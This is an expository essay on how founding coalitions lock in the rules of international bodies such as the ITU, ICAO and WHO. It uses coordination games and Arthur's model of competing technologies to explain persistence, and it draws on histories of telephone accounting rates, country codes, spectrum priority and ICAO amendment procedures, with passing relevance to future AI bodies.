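# How the founders of international bodies shape technical standards for decades, and what this suggests for AI

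## What it means for founders to lock in a standard

International organizations write many of the technical rules that daily life depends on. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) allocates radio frequencies and the codes that route telephone calls between countries. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets rules for aircraft, airports and crews. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. 3GPP, a partnership of regional telecommunications standards bodies in which companies do most of the work, writes the specifications for mobile networks. A limited group of states or companies started each of these bodies, and many of the people who now live under their rules are in countries that joined later. Governments are now setting up bodies for artificial intelligence, so it again matters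 in practice how much of what founders decide still binds members decades later, and why.

A technical standard is an agreed specification or procedure that lets equipment, operators or inspectors in different countries work together. When fire swept through Baltimore in the early twentieth century, crews from Philadelphia, Washington and New York came to help but mostly stood by because their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants. Büthe and Mattli (2010) point out in *Standards for global markets* that Baltimore did have standards, but they were local. Nobody has to follow a standard until a law or contract refers to it. That happens more and more, partly because the World Trade Organization (WTO) obliges its members to base technical regulations on international standards whenever possible.

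The founding coalition of a body is the set of states or companies that negotiated its first rules and held its first seats. Its secretariat is the permanent staff who prepare meetings, draft texts and keep records. Persistence means that a founding coalition's choice is still in force decades later, whatever the reason. American letter paper and the A4 sheet used almost everywhere else persisted side by side for decades, and few people noticed the difference until they began sending each other files to print.

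Path dependence is the process in which early events narrow later options. Lock-in is the narrower case in which a choice survives because changing it costs too much or the rules block change, even though influential members want something else. Some economists use the word only when the surviving choice is worse than an available alternative. That test is hard to apply to international rules, since a rule that is worse for one member is often better for another, and it is easier to observe what influential members want.

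### Four ways a founding choice can last

Treaty text is the most visible way founders lock in a standard. A founding treaty usually sets an amendment threshold, the share of members that must vote for, or ratify, a change. If the threshold gives particular members a veto, they can block any attempt to remove it. For example, Hanrieder (2015), in *The path-dependent design of international organizations*, observes that any change to the veto of the UN Security Council's five permanent members needs their own agreement. Members may defend such a position despite known drawbacks. The European Union's Lisbon Treaty foresaw a smaller European Commission, yet when Croatia joined in 2013 the member states kept one commissioner per country until 2019. Members who cannot meet the threshold often add new rules on top of old ones, which is called layering, so an unchanged clause may matter less each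 year. Negotiators can anticipate these effects, and Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states bargain harder over the terms of a regime the longer they expect it to last.

The installed base and switching costs, rather than any treaty clause, keep the world's wall sockets incompatible. The installed base is the equipment, training and contracts already built around a standard, and the switching cost is what a user must pay to move to another. A common plug would remove a trade barrier and in some countries improve safety, but Büthe and Mattli note that the change would take hundreds of millions of adapters and eventually the replacement of every outlet in many countries. When users adopt a standard in sequence, the switching cost becomes collective, because each user needs the others to move too. Farrell and Klemperer (2006) make this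 point in *Coordination and Lock-In*, their survey of the economics, and caution that lock-in is seldom absolute.

Control of agendas and staff is a less visible way to lock in a standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) together produce about 80 percent of international product standards. Each proposal passes through five stages, from a statement of scope to a detailed text for a vote, and participants may not return to a settled stage unless members reject the draft outright. A company that joins only for the vote can object to details, but others set the scope long before. Büthe and Mattli surveyed standards managers in the United States and four European countries in 2001–02 and received 1,385 usable responses. When asked why they had succeeded in influencing a standard, managers rated involvement, and early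 involvement, far above any other reason. This is the managers' own account, and it concerns the start of one standard rather than the founding of a whole body. But those present at the founding are also present at the start of everything the body writes. Permanent staff can also entrench themselves. The thematic "sectors" of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, have outlasted criticism from many member states.

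The remaining channel is an early claim to a scarce position. Unlike with a plug design, once one country holds a country code or a slice of radio spectrum, a neighbour may have to do without it. Latecomers choose from what the early claimants left. Operators can retune radios and planners can reassign numbers, so nothing physical protects an early claim. It lasts if the body's rules honour prior registration, or if an installed base of devices and directories has grown up around it.

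### Two blocs, one standard

A small game shows why moving first can matter more than being strong. Bloc 1 prefers standard X and bloc 2 prefers standard Y, but each would rather share the other's standard than have no common standard. The table lists bloc 1's payoff first.

| | Bloc 2 adopts X | Bloc 2 adopts Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Bloc 1 adopts X** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bloc 1 adopts Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

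Economists call this the Battle of the Sexes. If the blocs choose at the same moment, either common standard is stable once they reach it, but they can't predict from the payoffs which one it will be. The game also has an equilibrium in which each bloc chooses its favourite three times in five. They then choose different standards 52 percent of the time, and each earns 1.2 on average, less than the 2 it would get if both agreed on the other bloc's favourite.

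If bloc 1 chooses first and cannot reverse its choice, bloc 2 gets 2 by following and 0 by refusing, so it follows. Bloc 1 can foresee this, so it picks X and gets 3. Bloc 1 needs only the ability to commit itself, not greater power or a better standard. If it could easily reverse its choice, bloc 2 might adopt Y and wait for bloc 1 to switch.

Once both blocs use X, bloc 2 still prefers Y, but it would lose 2 by switching alone. If both switched, bloc 1 would lose 1 and bloc 2 would gain 1, so compensating bloc 1 would use up bloc 2's whole gain. Suppose bloc 2 then grows until a common Y is worth 5 to it. A joint switch would now give bloc 2 an extra 3 and still take only 1 from bloc 1, so bloc 2 could pay bloc 1 to agree if their combined switching costs were below 2. If those costs were above 2, X would remain even though the stronger bloc prefers Y. X would also remain, even with low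 switching costs, if bloc 1 held a veto and the blocs couldn't agree on a payment.

In practice, founders talk before they act. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares a committee that negotiates before anyone commits with a market in which one party leads and the others follow. In the model, the committee is slower but more likely to reach a common standard, and it does better overall even after accounting for the value of speed. A mixed system, in which members negotiate but may also commit on their own, does better still. Most international bodies resemble the mixed system, so a founder that has already built its preferred equipment can enter negotiations having made the first move.

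### A long line of adopters

Two blocs make one decision each, but the economist W. Brian Arthur studied what happens when many users choose one after another, in a 1989 article that grew out of Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. In his model, two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time in random order, choose once, and cannot wait. As an illustration, half the users value A at 10 and B at 8 when nobody else uses either, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value for everyone who comes later. The table shows the next user's payoffs when A already has 10 adopters.

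| Adopters of B | B's lead | User who prefers A: payoff from A / from B | User who prefers B: payoff from A / from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 20 / 19 | 18 / 21 |
| 12 | 2 | 20 / 20 | 18 / 22 |
| 13 | 3 | 20 / 21 | 18 / 23 |

When B leads by one user, everyone still chooses by their own taste. At a lead of two, users who prefer A are indifferent. Once the lead exceeds two, they choose B as well, so the lead grows with every new user and nobody picks A again. In general, a standard locks in once its lead exceeds the preference gap divided by the benefit each adopter adds, which here is 2 divided by 1.

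*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online mathematical note, treats the lead between technologies A and B as a random walk that ends at either of two barriers. If indifferent users flip a coin, one extra adopter of B at the start raises B's chance of taking the whole market from one half to five in seven, and two raise it to thirteen in fourteen. Late remedies are weak by comparison. When B leads by 50, a newcomer who prefers A needs a bonus of more than 48 to choose it.

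Arthur left the order of arrival to chance. One of his examples is an island where drivers happen to settle on one side of the road. A founding coalition makes the outcome depend much less on chance. If three states that prefer B adopt it together before anyone else chooses, B already leads by three, and every later member picks it regardless of its own preference. Farrell and Klemperer use the term "excess early power" for the general pattern in which early adopters' preferences count for more than those of later users.

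The model also allows outcomes without lock-in. Arthur found that two technologies can share a market if the benefits of a larger user base level off. Stronger preferences can also prevent lock-in. If the preference gap rises from 2 to 20, B needs a lead of more than 20, which may never arise among fewer than two hundred states, so rival standards could each keep a following. The model's users cannot confer with one another, but members of an international body can. Farrell and Saloner (1985) found in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* that firms with identical preferences and full information do not get stuck on an inferior standard, though firms with incomplete information can. Meetings of an international body supply some of that information, which ought to make its members less likely to get stuck than scattered consumers.

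### Rival explanations

A rule that has lasted seventy years may have lasted because it works. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) presume that states build institutions to further their own goals, and abandon those that don't benefit them over the long run. They give the example of intellectual property, which the countries that generate most patents moved to the WTO because enforcement was stronger there, although the World Intellectual Property Organization was the obvious place for it.

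*Rational Design* (2001), the article that closes a set of eight case studies, reports that nearly 70 percent of their findings strongly supported the theory's conjectures and about 11 percent strongly contradicted them. But the editors had not asked contributors to test the conjectures against rival theories, and they concluded that power needed fuller analysis. They also described what amounts to lock-in, though they did not use the term, when they granted that Japan and Germany play modest roles in the UN because the two countries have been unable to reverse the decision of 1944–45 to leave them off the Security Council.

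The other rival explanation is power. Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, looks at the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. In the two-bloc game, a common X and a common Y both lie on it. States disagree over which point to choose. Drawing on radio, telecommunications and satellite sensing, Krasner argues that their relative power decides which, and that rules shift when power shifts. On this view, founding terms last about as long as the founders' strength. Where the founders are still the strongest members, power and lock-in both predict that the founding terms will persist, so these cases can't show which explanation is right. The informative cases are those in which power shifted and the rule did not.

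Büthe and Mattli give a reason to doubt that power alone explains who has the advantage in international standards. The United States and Europe are about evenly matched in the resources that count in standards bodies, yet 93 percent of European respondents thought standards should be developed first and foremost at the international level, against 52 percent of Americans. American firms also reported more often that the first draft of an international standard differed from what they already did. Büthe and Mattli attribute these differences to how standard-setting is organized in each place. National standards bodies founded the IEC in 1906 and ISO in 1947, and one national member still represents each country there. European countries typically have a single national body, which fits this design, while the United States has several hundred competing ones. Europe's advantage may be an accident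 of history, in which case founding terms can favour some members for decades without anyone having planned it.

### Three questions, and the case of the World Health Organization

Three questions help to distinguish lock-in from other explanations for why a standard lasts. The first is whether the founders had a real alternative. If they didn't, the standard reflects the technology of the day and not their preferences. The second is whether members with influence later tried to change it. If none did, the likelier explanation is that it still serves them, though this test can miss some lock-in because, as Hanrieder warns, reformers who expect to lose may never try. The third is whether reformers failed because of the founding terms. If they failed because stronger members liked the standard as it stood, power explains the result.

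Hanrieder's study of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, provides an example of such evidence, though it concerns an organization's structure rather than a technical standard. WHO has six regional offices, whose directors owe their posts far more to the states in their region than to headquarters in Geneva. No other UN agency gives its regions as much autonomy.

In 1946, Britain and France favored a realistic alternative in which regional offices would do little more than gather information on epidemics and give advice. The obstacle was the Pan American Sanitary Bureau, which had served most of the Americas since 1902 and whose members held 20 of the 51 delegations at the founding conference. Under the conference's compromise, regional offices would be "integral parts" of WHO, its Executive Board would appoint their directors in agreement with the regional committees,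 and the Pan American bureau would join "in due course", by mutual consent.

Ratification then took nearly two years. The bureau advised its members to hold back their ratifications, and its director, Fred Soper, raised money to make the bureau too big to absorb. Under a 1949 agreement, it became WHO's office for the Americas but kept its independence. The five new regions copied the precedent. Their committees chose their own directors and the Executive Board confirmed the choice, which went well beyond what the constitution provided.

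Influential members tried to change this, though the first to try were middling powers. New Zealand in 1956, Australia in 1958 and Ireland in 1964 proposed more central control over the choice of directors, and the Board deadlocked. A stronger challenge came in 1987, when the Board members from the United States, the largest net contributor, and Guyana made a similar proposal, but the Board again reached no agreement. Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former Norwegian prime minister who served one term as director-general from 1998, reorganized headquarters within months of taking office and moved about 750 of its 1,200 staff to new posts, but the regional offices hardly cooperated with her plan for a single budget.

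It is less clear whether they failed because of the founding terms. The amendment threshold had nothing to do with the early defeats, because New Zealand, Australia and Ireland were asking the Board to apply the constitution as written. They lost because the regions had established a different practice while WHO was still weak, and because poorer states, which relied on regional offices for assistance, supported it. The arrangement was working for those states, so the argument of Koremenos and colleagues has some force here.

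Later decisions also strengthened the regions. Halfdan Mahler, director-general from 1973 to 1988, gave them control of their budgets and most of their staffing to win support for a primary health care programme. They then did little to carry it out, and in 1987 he complained that members too often treated decentralization as a "blank cheque for pocket money". But Mahler had to bargain because the regional directors already had their own electoral base, which dated from the founding years. Hanrieder argues that early winners used each reform to gain more, and her reading fits this sequence better than either rival explanation. It is still a judgement about an extreme case, and she notes that no coalition of major powers had ever threatened to leave WHO over the regions.

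## The ITU: telegraph tariffs, call signs and country codes

The ITU is the oldest international body of its kind, so its founders' choices have had the most time to lose their influence. Twenty states set it up in 1865 as the International Telegraph Union, and by 2015 it had 193 members. This section traces three early choices to their end: how national operators share the money from a message that crosses a border, how countries divide up radio call signs and telephone codes, and who has priority on a radio frequency. The founders of 1865 made only the first. Later members made the others when radio and automatic dialling arrived, so each choice had its own founding coalition.

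### Paris, 1865

In 1850 a telegram from Paris to Baden stopped at Strasbourg. A French operator wrote it out and handed it to a colleague from Baden, who translated it and sent it on across the Rhine. *Paris, 1865* (2015), ITU's anniversary history, gives this example and adds that Prussia needed 15 conventions with other German states to connect Berlin with Prussia's borders. Neighbouring states then formed two telegraph unions with different rules, an Austro-German one in 1850 and a western one around France in 1855.

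France invited the governments of Europe to Paris to replace both sets of rules with a single treaty. The twenty states that came included the Russian and Ottoman empires and seven states that are now part of Germany. Each delegation had one vote, and decisions required a simple majority. The conference started from a complete draft prepared by the French government. A committee chaired by the French director, and made up mostly of the heads of national telegraph administrations, then worked through the text in sixteen meetings.

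Only 11 of the 1865 convention's 63 articles were new, because the committee took most of the rest from the two earlier unions. The smaller Austro-German union had adopted the Morse apparatus for international lines in 1851. In 1857 it decided to put lasting legal terms in a convention and technical details in separate regulations, which officials could change without calling in diplomats. The ITU still works this way.

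The committee members were technical men with national interests. In *The Micro-politics of International Commissions*, Eijking finds that they included military officers, railway engineers and entrepreneurs who all had political favour at home. France planned to exclude Austria until the Swiss pointed out that lines to the east ran through Austrian territory. The Swiss government told its delegates to draw as many international telegrams as possible through Switzerland, because each one earned a transit fee.

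Britain had one of the largest telegraph networks in Europe but did not take part in the Paris conference. Private companies ran its lines until the state took over the inland telegraphs in 1870, and the treaty was between state administrations. According to ITU's *The 1865 International Telegraph Conference*, the delegates expected the British to follow the terms in practice. The signatories promised to impose the rules, as far as they could, on private companies operating under their authority.

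The United States was outside too. Private companies owned the North American lines, and France had sent its invitations to European governments. Balbi and Fickers's *The ITU as Actor, Arena, and Antenna of Techno-Diplomacy* describes a failed American attempt in the 1920s to set up a rival organization for cables and radio. The Americans joined fully only after a conference in Madrid in 1932 merged the telegraph and radio conventions. By then, state monopolies had written the rules for sharing revenue, and those rules later became expensive for the United States, which had the most competitive telephone industry.

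### Half the price of every call

Before 1865, telegraph administrations kept domestic prices low and balanced their budgets by charging foreigners. Carsten Tank Nielsen, head of the Norwegian telegraphs, recalled twenty years later that each administration had imposed "the highest possible charges on international and transit traffic". Norway, at the edge of the continent, suffered more than most. The Paris convention replaced these charges with a table of uniform rates in French francs. The administration that sold a telegram kept its own share of the price and owed the rest to the administrations that carried it onward.

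Telephone operators inherited the principle that the two ends of a connection share its revenue. The operators at either end of a route agree on a price for each minute of traffic, called the accounting rate. For every minute it sends, each operator pays half of that price, the settlement rate, to the other. Each operator decides separately what to charge its callers.

Suppose two countries agree on an accounting rate of $1.00 a minute and split it in half. Country A sends 1,000 minutes of calls to country B and receives 400. A owes B $500 for the calls it sent and B owes A $200, so A pays B $300. If A's customers call B for twice as many minutes the next year while B's call A for the same number, A's net payment rises to $800, even though neither operator has changed its price.

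The founders' successors had alternatives to accounting rates. Stern and Kelly's *Liberalization and Reform of International Telecommunication Settlement Arrangements* (1997) lists a flat fee per circuit, a per-minute price set by the receiving country, and "sender keeps all", in which operators don't pay each other. Several southern African countries used "sender keeps all" because their traffic was roughly in balance. Commonwealth countries pooled revenues or costs among themselves for nearly forty years while using accounting rates with everyone else. ITU recommendations permitted all of these methods, and operators could agree on others.

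Accounting rates suited a world in which each country had one operator. They were simple to administer, and Stern and Kelly note that they worked well as long as traffic in the two directions was roughly balanced. But they gave any country that received more calls than it made a reason to keep the rate high. Most operators charged well above cost and used the surplus to subsidize local service. Nielsen had complained of much the same practice in the age of the telegraph.

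Americans made far more international calls than they received. They paid less for them than most foreigners did, and immigrants in the United States tended to be richer than the relatives they called. In 1975 the country sent 51 million more minutes than it received. By 1995 the difference was 8.6 billion minutes, which cost American companies an average of 59 cents a minute, or about $5.1 billion in total. Mexico received 17 percent of that. The average American accounting rate had fallen by 43 percent in the previous five years, but traffic grew so fast that the deficit still rose by $3.3 billion.

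Competition at only one end of the line made matters worse. A foreign monopoly could play American companies off against each other, because any company that refused its price would lose the route to a rival that accepted, a practice the industry called whipsawing. Low American prices also encouraged callback services, in which a switch in the United States called a customer abroad back. The call then counted as American, so the settlement payment went abroad.

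The United States tried persuasion first. In 1990 its regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), complained that the deficit had grown by 17.3 percent in 1988 and that its efforts to draw attention to high rates had changed little. In 1992 the FCC set voluntary targets. The ITU recommended that members bring their rates closer to cost, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, also studied the problem. According to the ITU, the bodies that worked on reform between 1992 and 1997 had little success, and only three countries required their operators to disclose their rates.

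The FCC would have preferred a multilateral agreement, but in August 1997 it stopped waiting for one. Its *International Settlement Rates* (1997) capped what American companies could pay at 15 cents a minute to rich countries, 19 cents to middle-income countries and 23 cents to poor ones, with one to four years to comply. At 19 cents, country A in the example would pay $114 for its 600 extra minutes instead of $300. The FCC estimated that at least 70 percent of the $5.4 billion that Americans had paid in 1996 was a subsidy above cost. It promised to waive the caps if members reached an equivalent multilateral agreement.

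Parties representing more than 100 foreign governments, regulators and telephone companies argued in court that the FCC was regulating foreign companies, and that the ITU's 1988 treaty regulations left accounting rates to "mutual agreement" between operators. Judge Tatel (1999), writing for the court in *Cbl Wireless PLC v. FCC*, rejected both arguments. The court held that the FCC's order limited what American companies could pay, and that the same regulations recognized each country's right to set conditions for operators on its territory. Tatel wrote that American companies would do best if they all refused high rates, but that each had reason to accept them, and the order made them bargain as a group.

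Prices fell quickly. FCC staff later estimated that American consumers saved up to $38 billion between 1997 and 2002 (*International Settlements Policy and U.S.-International Accounting Rates*). That estimate covers the whole decline in settlement rates, which the order only partly caused. In February 1997, 69 countries with 95 percent of the world market had agreed at the WTO to open basic telecommunications to foreign competitors. Operators were also routing calls through third countries with lower rates, and the first internet telephone services avoided settlement. Where competition was strong, rates had already fallen below the caps, and American companies were paying 8 cents a minute to Sweden before the order took effect.

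On the three questions set out earlier, accounting rates come close to lock-in for about a decade. Alternatives existed, and the most powerful member, the United States, wanted change from the late 1980s at the latest. Reform failed at first because every new rate needed the consent of both operators, and the one receiving payments could refuse. The obstacle was the founding principle of agreement between administrations, together with the monopolies that had grown up around it, and not an amendment threshold. The United States eventually broke the arrangement without changing the treaty, by taking away its own companies' freedom to consent. Only a country with a very large market could have done that, so power explains the system's end better than its persistence.

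### One treaty, two versions

The clauses on accounting rates in the International Telecommunication Regulations, the treaty that members agreed in Melbourne in 1988, are still in force for many countries. Members met in Dubai in December 2012 to revise the treaty, and by then the dispute had shifted to the internet. An association of European telephone companies had suggested that networks sending internet traffic should pay the networks that deliver it, which would have extended the old principle of shared charges to a system that had developed without it. The final text left out this idea and treated accounting rates as one option alongside ordinary commercial agreements. But it also included articles on network security and unsolicited bulk messages, and an attached resolution gave the ITU a role in internet matters.

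At the close of the 2012 conference, 89 of the 144 delegations entitled to sign did so. Russia, China and many African and Arab states signed, while the United States, Britain, Japan and most of the European Union were among the 55 that did not. A majority at the ITU can adopt a text, but a state that does not accept the new treaty stays bound by the old one. Two versions of the treaty are therefore in use at once, which is an extreme form of layering. The 1988 text applies between a state that accepted the 2012 text and one that kept the 1988 text.

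Members have argued about this ever since. ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026) sums up the third review since 2017, which took six meetings between 2023 and 2026, and records disagreement on nearly every point. Some members see no practical problem in having two versions of the regulations, while others think it damages the ITU's image. One group surveyed operators in its region and found none that used the regulations, while another found that operators in its region applied them and sometimes cited them in contracts. Some members would drop the accounting-rate clauses or leave them to regional agreements, and others see no need to repeal anything.

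The dispute no longer divides members as it did in 1865 or 1997. The RCC, a group of communications administrations from former Soviet states, reports in *Final Meeting of ITU Expert Group on International Telecommunication Regulations Concludes* (2026) that Belarus, Tajikistan and two Russian operators were among those who proposed further steps towards revising the regulations in January 2026. CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* describes an African proposal, submitted two days before the ITU's four-yearly conference opened in Doha on 9 November 2026, to amend the terms on which members review the regulations. The conference's closing announcement left questions about the ITU's role in internet governance unresolved, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*.

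The accounting-rate clauses therefore persist mainly because keeping them does little harm. The countries that suffered most from the system stopped using it years ago, and many of them also refuse a new treaty because they fear what else it might contain. Judging the founders' influence by the treaty text would badly overestimate it.

### Letters and digits

Early radio operators needed call signs to know who was calling. States dealt with radio in separate conventions from 1906, and after the London conference of 1912 the ITU's bureau in Bern published a list that gave each country its own initial letters for call signs. The naval and commercial powers of the day got every call sign beginning with certain letters. The United States still has K, N and W, Britain has G and M, France has F and Italy has I. Later conferences reassigned some blocks of call signs, but the general pattern is more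 than a century old.

As membership grew, the ITU ran short of letter combinations. Three letters give only 17,576, and the early members had taken most of them in bulk. After the Second World War the ITU added blocks that begin with a digit, which went largely to newcomers such as Ghana (9G) and Nigeria (5N). States also choose the letters painted on their aircraft from their radio blocks. Indian planes carry VT, from a block that dates from British rule. Indian politicians have complained about the colonial association and looked for something closer to "India" or "Bharat", but I belongs to Italy and B to China. India could repaint its fleet with letters from one of its other blocks but has not done so, which suggests that the government does not think the change is worth the cost of paint and paperwork.

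Telephone country codes came half a century later. In 1947 the American company AT&T drew up a single numbering plan for the United States and Canada. When the ITU's telephone committee divided the world into numbering zones in the early 1960s, it gave that network the code 1. Europe, with many countries and most of the remaining telephones, got two zones, 3 and 4. Africa got 2, and the Soviet Union had 7 to itself. AT&T resembles a founder in Farrell and Saloner's mixed system that builds the equipment it prefers before negotiating.

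Members could have chosen differently, since nothing in the technology links the digit 1 to North America. The early claimants also took a large share of the possible numbers, because a one-digit code uses up a tenth of them and a three-digit code only a thousandth. But this does latecomers little harm. The ITU allows 15 digits in an international number, so Nigeria, whose code is 234, has 12 left for its own use, enough for a trillion telephone numbers.

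The few states that strongly wanted new codes mostly got them. When the Soviet Union broke up, Russia and Kazakhstan kept +7 and the other thirteen republics moved to codes of their own. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took theirs from the range that East Germany had used until reunification. Kosovo, however, obtained +383 only in 2016, after reaching an agreement with Serbia. Until then, its callers relied on the codes of Serbia, Monaco and Slovenia. The ITU had plenty of spare codes, but Serbia's objection to Kosovo's statehood had held up the assignment.

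Call signs and country codes thus pass the first of the three questions, because the founders had real alternatives, but fail the second, because no influential member has seriously tried to undo their choices. Hanrieder's warning that some reformers never try because they expect to lose seems to have little relevance here, since the former Soviet republics changed codes readily. Switching costs are high and a different digit would bring almost no benefit, so the allocations persist without anyone having to defend them.

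### First on the register

Two radio stations that use the same frequency within range of each other interfere, so one has to give way. From 1906 governments reported their coastal stations to a bureau in Bern, and over the next decades its list became evidence of which station had used a frequency first. In 1947 the ITU created a board to examine each new entry. A government notifies the ITU of a frequency it wants to use, and engineers check whether the new station would interfere with those already on the register. If it passes, later stations have to avoid interfering with it.

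In 1947 the members tried to replace the accumulated list with one built from scratch on engineering principles and each country's needs. The work stalled within a few years, partly because of Cold War quarrels, and priority by date remained for most uses. Countries that were still colonies at the time could register little on their own account.

Satellites made the rule matter far more. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and appears to stand still, so it is well suited to relaying telephone calls and television. All such satellites share a single ring, and those that use the same frequencies to serve the same area must be spaced apart. At a spacing of two degrees, for example, the ring has room for 180. By the 1970s developing countries could see the United States, the Soviet Union and a few others registering the best positions decades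 before developing countries could afford a launch. In 1976 a group of equatorial states signed a declaration in Bogotá claiming sovereignty over the parts of the ring above their territory, but no other country accepted the claim.

The ITU was a better place to press the case, because each member has one vote there. At its 1979 world radio conference in Geneva, developing countries won a resolution calling for another conference to guarantee all countries fair access to the orbit in practice. That conference met in two sessions, in 1985 and 1988, and gave every member a reserved position with enough frequencies for a national satellite, whether or not it was ready to launch one. A similar plan from 1977 already covered satellites broadcasting television directly to homes in Europe, Africa and Asia.

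These were real gains, but the reserved positions lay in frequency bands that few operators were using. In the busy bands, where the industrial countries had built their satellites and ground stations, earlier filings still had priority. Some small states learned to use this rule themselves. Tonga, with about 100,000 people, filed for sixteen orbital positions around 1990. After protests it ended up with a handful, which it leased to foreign companies. The filing date now also matters for large constellations in low orbit. Since 2019 their owners have had to launch satellites in stages to keep their claims, with 10 percent in place two years after the initial seven-year deadline. In 2024 Côte d'Ivoire, Cameroon, South Africa and Tanzania raised concerns about low-orbit services with the expert group on the telecommunication regulations.

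Krasner's 1991 argument that power determines which of several workable rules states adopt rests partly on this history. He compared four areas. In cross-border broadcasting and satellite sensing, a strong state could do what it wanted without anyone's cooperation, and states that disagreed about principles never settled on common rules. In radio spectrum and telecommunications, states did agree on rules, because a state that ignores everyone else's frequencies ruins its own signal. Priority by date and a plan with reserved shares both keep signals apart, but they favour different states. According to Krasner, the industrial countries got priority by date because they were strong, and the reserved shares came when power shifted towards the developing countries.

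Krasner also described three ways a strong state can use its power in such a contest. It can decide who takes part, decide who moves first, or change what the other side gains and loses from each choice. The ITU's history has examples of all three. France chose whom to invite in 1865, AT&T had its numbering plan before the zones existed, and the FCC's 1997 order, issued six years after Krasner wrote, changed the payoffs for every foreign monopoly on an American route.

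His account is weaker on timing. Balbi and Fickers divide the ITU's history into a European period until 1947, an American one until the early 2000s, and a recent period in which China and other emerging powers have gained influence. The accounting-rate system lasted fifty years after 1947, though it should have changed much sooner if rules simply followed power. It probably lasted because it cost the United States little until the American market became competitive and American callers multiplied. Until then, the United States had the power to change the system but no motive to do so.

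The evidence on frequency priority is less clear. An alternative existed, and a majority of members tried to change the rule, but they stopped short of the busy bands. The two explanations predict the same result there, because the installed satellites and ground equipment would have been expensive to move and the states that owned them were also the strongest members. The partial victory is more informative. The developing countries had little money and few satellites in 1979, so their influence in Geneva came from their votes. The rule that every delegation has one vote goes back to the Paris conference. European empires later used it to collect extra votes for their colonies, a practice still disputed in Madrid in 1932, and the colonies took over those votes when they became independent. If Krasner counts votes as power, part of the power he measures came from a founding rule.

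## ICAO: the rules of civil aviation after 1944

Civil aviation is a better test than radio frequencies of whether a standard lasts because of its founders' power or because equipment that uses it is already installed. In 1944 the United States called the conference that created ICAO, and two years later delegates from many countries recommended American radio navigation and landing systems as world standards. In 1978 ICAO chose a replacement for the landing system. The United States had developed the replacement with Australia and lobbied hard for it, but most airports still use the old system.

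### Chicago, 1944

ICAO replaced the International Commission for Air Navigation in Paris. The commission updated the technical rules of the first general treaty on flying between countries, which the victors of the First World War drew up in 1919. Five powers (the United States, France, Italy, Japan and the British Empire) gave themselves enough votes to outvote all other members combined, until an amendment in 1926 gave each state one vote. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and in 1928 it helped draw up a separate convention for the Americas in Havana. Two treaties with different rules then covered different parts of the world, as with the telegraph before 1865.

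After consulting its main allies, the United States invited 55 states to a November 1944 conference in Chicago. It did not invite Germany, Japan or Italy. According to ICAO, 54 states came and 52 signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation on 7 December. The Soviet Union recalled its delegates while they were on their way, objecting to the presence of Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, and did not join ICAO until 1970.

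The delegates disagreed sharply about commercial rules. The United States, which had most of the world's transport aircraft, wanted airlines to compete freely on international routes, while Britain wanted an international authority to share out the traffic. They never settled this, and governments have traded landing rights in separate agreements ever since. ICAO got its main powers over technical matters, on which agreement was easier.

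A provisional organization worked in Montreal until the Convention came into force on 4 April 1947. ICAO is still based there, despite a bid by Qatar in 2013 to host it. The provisional organization's Council had 21 seats. *The CAA, PICAO, and the Establishment of International Aviation Standards*, a history by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, lists the first 20 members and adds that the Council held the last seat for the Soviet Union before giving it to Ireland. Edward Warner, an American official, presided over the Council until 1957. The first secretary-general, Albert Roper, had held the same post at the Paris commission. Members of the new body agreed to leave both older treaties, but they kept the Paris treaty's opening principle, that every state has complete sovereignty over the air above its territory.

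### Two ways to change a rule

ICAO's technical rules are in annexes to the Convention, which now contain more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices. Members must follow a standard unless they notify ICAO that they depart from it, while they should try to follow recommended practices.

A proposal usually starts with a panel of specialists or a meeting open to all member states. The Air Navigation Commission, a group of technical experts appointed by the Council, reviews the draft, sends it to every member state for comment and then reviews it again. The Council adopts the text if two-thirds of its members, now 27 of 40, vote for it. Member states then have a few months to register their disapproval, and the text takes effect unless more than half of them, now 97 of 193, do so.

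A state that cannot or will not follow a standard can notify ICAO of the difference. ICAO's *Manual on Notification and Publication of Differences* (2019) quotes the relevant article of the Convention, which covers any state that "finds it impracticable to comply in all respects". When the Council amends a standard, a state has sixty days to give notice. American controllers, for example, give pilots the air pressure in inches of mercury, while ICAO's unit is the hectopascal. But over the high seas ICAO's rules of the air apply without exceptions, and a state need not recognize another state's pilot and aircraft certificates unless the requirements for them are at least as strict as ICAO's. A country whose airlines want to fly abroad therefore has good reason to comply.

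ICAO treats silence as consent, so a state that ignores a new standard is bound by it. Under the ITU's system, by contrast, a state that ignores the 2012 telecommunication treaty stays bound by the 1988 one. This difference helps explain why ICAO could revise its technical rules so often. The Council adopted the annex on aeronautical telecommunications in 1949, and by 1960 it was voting on the 35th amendment. Some researchers have proposed a similar body for AI.

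Changing the Convention itself is much harder. Two-thirds of the Assembly, where each member has one vote, must approve an amendment, and then at least two-thirds of all members must ratify it. Even popular amendments have taken years. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Assembly agreed unanimously in 1984 to amend the Convention to ban the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight, but the ban did not come into force until 1998. Members have enlarged the Council five times, and the wait for ratification has generally grown.

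| Seats on the Council | Assembly approved | In force | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 to 27 | June 1961 | July 1962 | 1 year |
| 27 to 30 | March 1971 | January 1973 | 2 years |
| 30 to 33 | October 1974 | February 1980 | 5 years |
| 33 to 36 | October 1990 | November 2002 | 12 years |
| 36 to 40 | October 2016 | June 2026 | 10 years |

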